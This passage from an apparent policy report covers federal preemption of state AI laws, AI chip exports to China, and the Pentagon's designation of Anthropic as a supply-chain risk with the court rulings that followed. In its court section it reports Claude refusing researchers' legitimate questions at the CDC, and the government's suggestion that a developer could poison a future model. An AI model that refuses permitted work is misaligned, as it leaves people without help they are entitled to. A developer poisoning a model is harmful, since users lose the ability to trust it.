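Most of the order's mechanism depends on a list of "onerous" state laws, which the Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to identify in a published evaluation. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The second category matters for frontier developers because California and New York regulate them mainly through disclosure. In late April, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)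 still described the evaluation only as having been due, and it is unclear whether Commerce ever published it.

The first source of pressure is litigation. On 9 January 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to sue states over their AI laws. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) repeats the order's grounds for suing: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* stresses that creating the task force changed no company's obligations. Those would change only if the department sued and a court issued an injunction.

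The department's main case so far has been against Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to prevent discrimination by algorithms in areas such as mortgage lending and hiring. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join on 24 April. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies guard against unintentional differences in outcome between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument has little to do with a patchwork of state rules. If it succeeded, it would threaten state laws on algorithmic bias but would not obviously affect a law that requires safety reports from frontier developers.

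No court ruled on the challenge to Colorado's AI law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration could fairly count this as a success, since the law it objected to is gone. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they weren't its only cause. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that Polis had "reservations" about the act when he signed it in 2024, and Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says efforts to amend and delay it were already under way.

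The Justice Department has since given less prominence to suing states. The National Law Review notes that the broader task force that absorbed this work in the autumn is also meant to deal with misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

The second source of pressure on states is federal funding. The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021, has $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. States can spend part of it on things other than building networks, such as training workers or connecting clinics. The order directs Commerce to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for these "non-deployment" funds, as far as federal law allows. It also calls for every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already has an onerous AI law could keep a discretionary grant by signing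 a binding agreement not to enforce the law for as long as it receives the money.

About $21 billion of the broadband money remains. *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported on 3 September that Commerce had postponed its guidance on other uses, in which it will have to identify the states barred because of their AI laws. The guidance had still not appeared at the end of that month, and *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, had written to complain. New Hampshire alone had nearly $200 million waiting. The threat may have discouraged some state legislators, though that would be hard to detect. For now, states that pass no AI laws are waiting for the money too, which weakens the incentive to avoid such laws.

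The third approach is agency rules. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC's 90-day period starts only when the Commerce Department publishes its list. Broadband Breakfast's November account of the main federal attempts at preemption does not include an FCC standard.

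The FTC has made more progress. The order gave it until March to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws, and on 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed statement. The statement's reasoning is that federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and a company does so if its model gives less truthful answers than it could and users aren't told. On this reasoning, a state law that requires less truthful answers forces companies to break federal law, which overrides state law when the two conflict.

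The argument depends on states requiring false outputs, and the December order said only that Colorado's law "may even" do so. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes the FTC's target as undisclosed steering of outputs, so a company might satisfy both laws by telling its users about the changes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The proposed statement used Colorado's AI Act as its example about seven weeks after Polis had signed the act's replacement.

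### The framework sent to Congress

The order also directed Sacks and Kratsios to draft legislation, since only a statute could securely preempt state rules. The White House sent Congress its framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override those rules, protect children and shield communities from the energy costs of AI. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

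Congress had not enacted it by December. The only AI law the current Congress had passed by August 2026 made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. In July Cruz postponed his committee's work on a package of AI bills because members could not agree. A bipartisan draft of a federal framework also stalled that summer, which Mondaq attributes to opposition to preemption.

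Meanwhile, states kept passing AI laws. California's frontier model law, which requires companies to be open about safety, took effect in January 2026. Illinois then became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. In June, six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI.

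### Why preemption divided Republicans

Preemption affects Republicans differently depending on whether they hold federal or state office. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) notes that California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016. Republicans in Congress who override those laws are mostly overriding Democrats. But Republican governors who accept preemption give up their own powers, which helps explain why Sanders and DeSantis resisted a president they otherwise support. Republican-controlled Texas has had its own AI law in force since January 2026.

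Concerns about child safety deepened the division. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general demanded that 13 technology companies test their chatbots for safety and warn users about them. A ban on state AI laws would have taken away these officials' main tool before Congress gave them another.

Under Trump's order, the proposed federal legislation must not preempt state laws on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI. The order's sections on lawsuits and funding contain no such exceptions, so on paper the Justice Department could sue over a state law on children and chatbots. The department avoided a fight over child safety by choosing Colorado's anti-discrimination law as its first target, since few Republicans would defend that law.

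The populists also object because they expect Congress to write weak rules or none if the states can't act. Technology investors see the same state laws as a cost that falls most heavily on the small companies they fund, since start-ups often can't afford lawyers in every state as large developers can. The investors had Sacks in the White House to help write the order, and the governors had no one comparable.

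### The case for one standard, and the reply

The best argument for preemption is that AI products cross state borders. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so the strictest state can set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Republican Reps. Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York told the Commerce Department that states had enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, almost 50% more than the year before. Langworthy warned that a patchwork of state laws would weaken America's "competitive edge" against China (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy Send Letter*).

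The total is a poor measure of the burden on any one company. One of California's new laws, for example, requires real-estate brokers and salespeople to disclose digitally altered photographs, which matters little to a company training frontier models. A better example of the problem is the difference between Illinois, which requires audits, and California and New York, which require disclosure. A frontier developer has to comply with all three, although a company that meets the Illinois standard may find the other two fairly easy to meet.

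Critics reply that the administration is trying to remove state rules before there is a national one to replace them. Trump's order promises a standard that protects children, copyright and communities, but it directs action against the states "until such a national standard exists". A year later, Congress has not passed one. If the lawsuits and funding threats had worked as intended, the states would have dropped their rules, leaving only general law on matters such as fraud and product liability. Anyone who thinks frontier models need specific rules would regard this as a gap, though accelerationists like Sacks would not.

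The debate will change in January, when Democrats take over both chambers of Congress. The Frontier Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable laws or laws protecting minors. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan proposed in November to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Politico reported that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would set a national minimum that states could exceed, so companies would not get the single set of rules that the administration has asked for. Trump could veto such a bill, and Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

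## Why do chip sales to China divide the coalition?

Accelerationists and China hawks disagree about whether chip sales to China help or hurt America's lead. The sales have set the White House against Republican committee chairs in Congress, just as preemption set it against Republican governors.

### Why chips matter

Developers train a frontier model on thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, over weeks or months. They need more accelerators to run the finished model for its users. A developer with too few has to train smaller models, try fewer experiments or serve fewer customers, even if it has good ideas. Governments can control chips more easily than ideas because only a few companies make the best chips.

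Nvidia is the leading supplier. Its recent chips belong to the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, of which Rubin is the newest. The H200 and H20 are both Hopper chips. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with Biden's export limits.

### How the administration loosened the rules

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. But companies in Southeast Asia could still buy them legally, install them in data centres and rent the computing power to Chinese firms. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule was part of a global plan to cap the number of chips various countries could buy, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, just before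 companies had to comply.

The rental route then stayed open for another 18 months. Under the interim rule of November 2026, exporters need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator can also need a licence for chips it already has, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Commerce issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, so at least some of the pressure to close the gap seems to have come from outside Commerce.

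The policy on the H20 changed direction twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. Commerce carried out the decision in January 2026 with a rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that the conditions include a 25% government share of the revenue, and that the rule also covers AMD's comparable MI325X. Nvidia also asked to sell Blackwell chips, but the administration did not approve the request.

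### How many chips China received

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export law to publish the records on AI chips for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that Commerce approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Business Today compares the figures for four buyers with the dates the Pentagon added them to its list of Chinese military companies.

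| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then from June |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then from June |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then from June |
| All buyers | 3.4 million | 879,000 | |

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips went to companies on the Pentagon's list. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quotes him and reports Commerce's reply that the January rule added significant national-security requirements. But McGuire's figure counts approvals, not deliveries, and according to Business Today, only Tencent was on the list when Commerce approved its chips. Tencent's share was about 17%. Commerce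 still needs to explain why it granted Tencent's request in full a year after the Pentagon listed the company.

Far fewer chips were delivered than approved. None had shipped by May, and in July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Mast's committee that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia's accounts are the best evidence of volume. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Even at only $20,000 each, that would be 120,000 chips, about a seventh of the number approved. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped these shipments, and gave no reason.

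### The case for selling

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese companies that build on American chips will keep needing American chips and software, and that if they can't buy American, they will pay Chinese manufacturers to catch up. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the current controls with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions.

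His main evidence from the chip industry is that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But Washington had already allowed H200 sales by then, and Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo said that Beijing had "blocked U.S. AI chips, protecting its own industry". Huawei's growth is therefore partly due to Chinese protection as well as American controls. Looser American rules can't make China dependent on American chips if Beijing blocks them.

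The sellers also say foreign revenue pays for American research. At the moment this is a weak argument for sales to China, which made up about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter. Nvidia has since told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from China, but still forecasts record sales. The sellers could reply that the Chinese market would be worth far more if both governments opened it.

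Industry groups have a better argument about customers outside China, who they say might choose Chinese suppliers to avoid licensing and compulsory tracking. These requirements would also affect AMD, and Microsoft and OpenAI, which are trying to build data centres abroad.

### The case for holding back

The hawks argue that computing power is China's main shortage, and the licence records offer some support for this. Chinese buyers sought 3.4 million American chips over about six months, almost six times as many as Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough, since companies may ask for more than they expect to get and one accelerator can be far more powerful than another. Some buyers may also simply prefer Nvidia's software.

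Chinese companies' efforts to get round the controls are further evidence. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott saying that "the key must be thrown away". Companies with enough good chips at home would have little reason to rent them abroad.

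China's government kept H200s out for months, though, which complicates the hawks' case. It probably would not have done so if it were desperate for computing power. Chinese companies may be short of chips while the country's leaders accept the shortage in order to build a domestic industry.

### What evidence would settle it

Much of the dispute depends on whether an American chip sold in China replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. If Huawei can make as many accelerators as its customers want, each H200 takes business away from it, as the sellers hope. If it can't, Huawei sells everything it makes anyway, and each H200 adds to China's computing power. So Huawei's shipments alone can't show which side is right. Unsold Huawei chips while H200s were available would support the sellers' argument, and a long waiting list for Huawei chips would support the hawks'. Huawei's results for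 the second half of 2026 could provide an early test, because Nvidia made most of its H200 sales in that period.

The performance of Chinese models is another test of both sides' arguments. If a Chinese developer matched the best American models after training only on Chinese chips, the hawks' case would be much weaker. The sellers' claim about dependence would also be weaker, since the developer would have managed without Nvidia. The hawks' case would be stronger if Chinese models fell further behind and their developers blamed a lack of chips. A strong Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips would be harder to interpret, because hawks would blame poor enforcement and sellers would take it as proof that controls don't work.

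### The Nvidia affair

On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former top executive at Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power to customers including Alibaba. Swan, Haberman and colleagues report in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* that surveillance showed Alice Huang had a close relationship with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who is not related to her.

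The intelligence finding rests on accounts from unnamed people with knowledge of classified material. The Straits Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), which republishes a later Times article, says she was in touch with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. She did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment, and the Chinese embassy called the claims "groundless smears and slanders". It is not publicly known what information she passed on, if any, or how valuable it was. When officials first briefed Trump in 2025, they did not believe that Jensen Huang knew she was gathering intelligence. Some senior officials now doubt that he could have been unaware.

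Chip sales to China divide the coalition because its members disagree about whether the sales strengthen or weaken the American lead in AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has argued that selling some chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and denies Huawei customers. China hawks such as Representative John Moolenaar argue that the chips help China's military and its AI companies catch up. Trump sided with the first group in 2025, when he allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip in July and announced in December that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

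Trump openly acknowledged his part in this. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes him as saying that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do". A person familiar with the matter said that Vance had also pressed the directors. Attack of the Fanboy relays a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage, which a Pentagon official denied. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports Trump's statement that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. But the Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed for smuggling.

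Commerce began that investigation in late 2024, after an official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Megaspeed says it follows the law and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Singapore's authorities questioned her that year and released her. On the day of Huang's reinstatement, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them.

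Huang testified under oath to Scott's committee on 3 December. He conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, but said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. He also testified that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Five months after that listing, Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Trade records cited by Swan and colleagues suggest that Megaspeed and its affiliates kept buying Nvidia products in 2026, often through intermediaries. Huang told the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia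 CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

For the coalition, Trump's conduct matters more than Jensen Huang's. Officials told the Times that advisers had informed the president at least twice about Alice Huang's links to the spy agency and her relationship with Nvidia's chief. Trump chose not to intervene because he saw Jensen Huang as a valuable ally and Nvidia as essential to the economy and the stock market. Current and former officials also said that investigations and proposed trade sanctions involving Nvidia or China had stalled in the Commerce Department. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure in the Megaspeed case. Lutnick is due to testify publicly on 17 December, and the Banking Committee has voted to subpoena him if he doesn't appear.

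### The chip bills in Congress

Congress was moving towards tighter limits before the scandal. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act. By July Beijing was objecting to a move to add that bill and two others to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But a year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from the 2025 defence bill. That measure would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before they went to China.

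The affair and the Democrats' election victory made that harder to repeat. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act without endorsing it. On 3 December Scott became the last lawmaker to approve adding the three bills to the final package, according to people who spoke anonymously to Eastland. They would do the following:

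- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent overseas. Nvidia and other companies once called tracking possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking software.
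- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would direct the administration to impose controls on foreign suppliers after a period of negotiation. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies such as the Dutch firm ASML could still do so with American permission.

As Eastland describes it, the sales ban starts one generation above the H200, so it would not by itself end the trade Trump approved. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. The bill would make that position law, so he could no longer offer those chips to Beijing in a trade negotiation. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and Trump has to sign it.

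## Why did the Pentagon act against Anthropic, and what have the courts decided?

In early 2026, while the administration was letting Nvidia sell more chips to China, it tried to shut Anthropic out of government business. The dispute was about two military uses of its AI model, Claude, that Anthropic would not allow. The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin wrote the order in August, using the emails, posts and memos behind the government's decisions.

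### The contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had a version for national-security work, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These terms don't seem to have worried the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

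The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which left his negotiator, Emil Michael, little room to compromise. Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December until early March.

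### The case for each side

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law, not suppliers, should set limits on the military. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes. The objection applies even so, because if one supplier can forbid a lawful use, others can forbid more, and commanders would have to plan around each company's terms.

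As a practical example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Few commanders would accept that during an attack. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a similar argument. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

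Anthropic's argument about weapons was technical. Amodei said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He based this on how the company's models behaved in training and testing, and said he was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise.

Amodei's argument about surveillance was mainly legal. He said AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection. He also said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

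This offer is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, since a customer who can leave isn't bound by the supplier's terms for long. The Pentagon could reply that leaving takes time. When Trump and Hegseth cut Anthropic off, they allowed six months for the change. If the Pentagon really wanted neither use, the two sides were mostly arguing about who would decide in future, which is hard to compromise on in a contract.

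### The last week of February

By late February both sides had made their case in public. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth had said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei announced that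 the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, had six months to stop. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the changeover.

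A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk, and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He wrote that the decision was final.

Agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for the government, suspended Anthropic's models, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. On 2 March Bessent announced that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

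Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation does

Congress passed the first of the two statutes Hegseth used, section 3252, in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation of Anthropic under section 3252 unprecedented. The second statute was section 4713 of title 41, part of the 2018 supply-chain act.

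Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, whether the supplier sells to the Pentagon directly or through another contractor. He cannot use it to bind other agencies or to tell defence contractors whom to deal with in the rest of their business. For example, a company that writes targeting software for the Pentagon might have to keep Claude out of that software, but it could still use Claude to answer emails from its commercial customers.

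Hegseth's post had gone much further. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported his ban on all commercial activity, but contractors could not count on that in March. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars.

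### Why the case went to two courts

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. It challenged the section 4713 order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because the 2018 act provides for review there. It challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's post in the district court in San Francisco.

In both courts, Anthropic mainly claimed that the government had punished it for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing, violating the Fifth. It also claimed that Hegseth had exceeded his statutory powers and acted arbitrarily. In San Francisco, it added that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

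The courts soon reached different decisions. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from carrying out Trump's ban, Hegseth's post or the section 3252 designation. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 order while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military gets vital AI technology during an active conflict. The court did not decide whether the order was legal, and it agreed to hear the case quickly. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche still called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", as Fox News' *US military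 confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reports.

### The ruling in California

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her free speech finding relied heavily on the government's own words. The main basis for the designation was a four-page memo of 2 March, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited the company's insistence on its terms and its alleged demand for an "approval role" in operations.

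The government argued that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years without recording any concern about supply-chain risk.

She also held that section 3252 did not cover what Anthropic had done. It deals with the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

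Michael had at first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during a military operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down Claude once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before they use it. The government dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin held that the government's only remaining ground, its distrust of Anthropic, was not enough.

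The procedure was also poor. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead. Except for a vendor's background report of 26 February, every document offered in support of the designation was dated after Hegseth announced it. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and showed no emergency that would have justified the haste.

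Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed some of its claims against agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim steps. She cancelled the designation and made her injunction permanent, but she did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the Pentagon can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The ruling in Washington

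On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 order by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes that Trump appointed both.

The courts differed partly because the two statutes are worded differently. The 2018 act covers tampering by "any person", while section 3252 refers to an "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority therefore did not require hostile intent and had no need to reject Lin's reading of the older law. The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touches the model again. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 act also required malice, according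 to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. Steptoe reports that it relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a potential operation would break its terms of use. If a model refused an instruction during combat, people could die.

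Both incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The majority's general worry is still reasonable, since a model that has unexpectedly refused one legitimate request may refuse another. But it applies to every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests, including Anthropic's competitors.

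The two courts contradict each other on free speech, and the statutes don't explain why. The D.C. Circuit found that the order followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. Lin had found on the same events that the government was punishing public criticism. Lin also thought that the result might have been different if the Pentagon had followed the rules, while the D.C. Circuit majority called the failure to give Anthropic a hearing harmless.

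The outside briefs in the Washington case did not split along the usual political lines. The libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, technology trade groups, former military leaders and employees of OpenAI and Google all supported Anthropic. Thayer filed a brief supporting the government. Many accelerationists want the government to leave AI companies alone, a position that made the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic hard to defend.

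### Agencies kept working with Anthropic

Weeks after the ban, several agencies were interested in Anthropic's new Mythos model. On 7 April the company announced a programme to use it for cyber defence, after briefing senior officials. On 17 April Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks about it with senior White House officials, whom Lin's order does not name. The order also cites news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it.

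Lin's injunction had suspended Trump's ban by then, so civilian agencies could use Anthropic's products. The NSA is harder to explain because it belongs to the Pentagon, where the section 4713 order was still in force. Lin treated the contacts as evidence that the government did not fear sabotage. It is also possible that officials thought Mythos safe enough for finding software flaws but did not want Claude in weapons systems. Anthropic was offering national-security customers free help, so the NSA may not have needed to buy anything.

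Michael's email of 4 March is the best evidence that a named official wanted a settlement. The email is odd because two days earlier he had described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". He may have seen the designation as leverage, or have wanted Claude on his own terms all along. Lin thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company. By August, however, the government was still defending the designation and Trump's ban in court.

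### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that companies will be reluctant to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

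On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit will probably grant one, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending in early December.

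| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 order |
|---|---|---|
| Whose tampering the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
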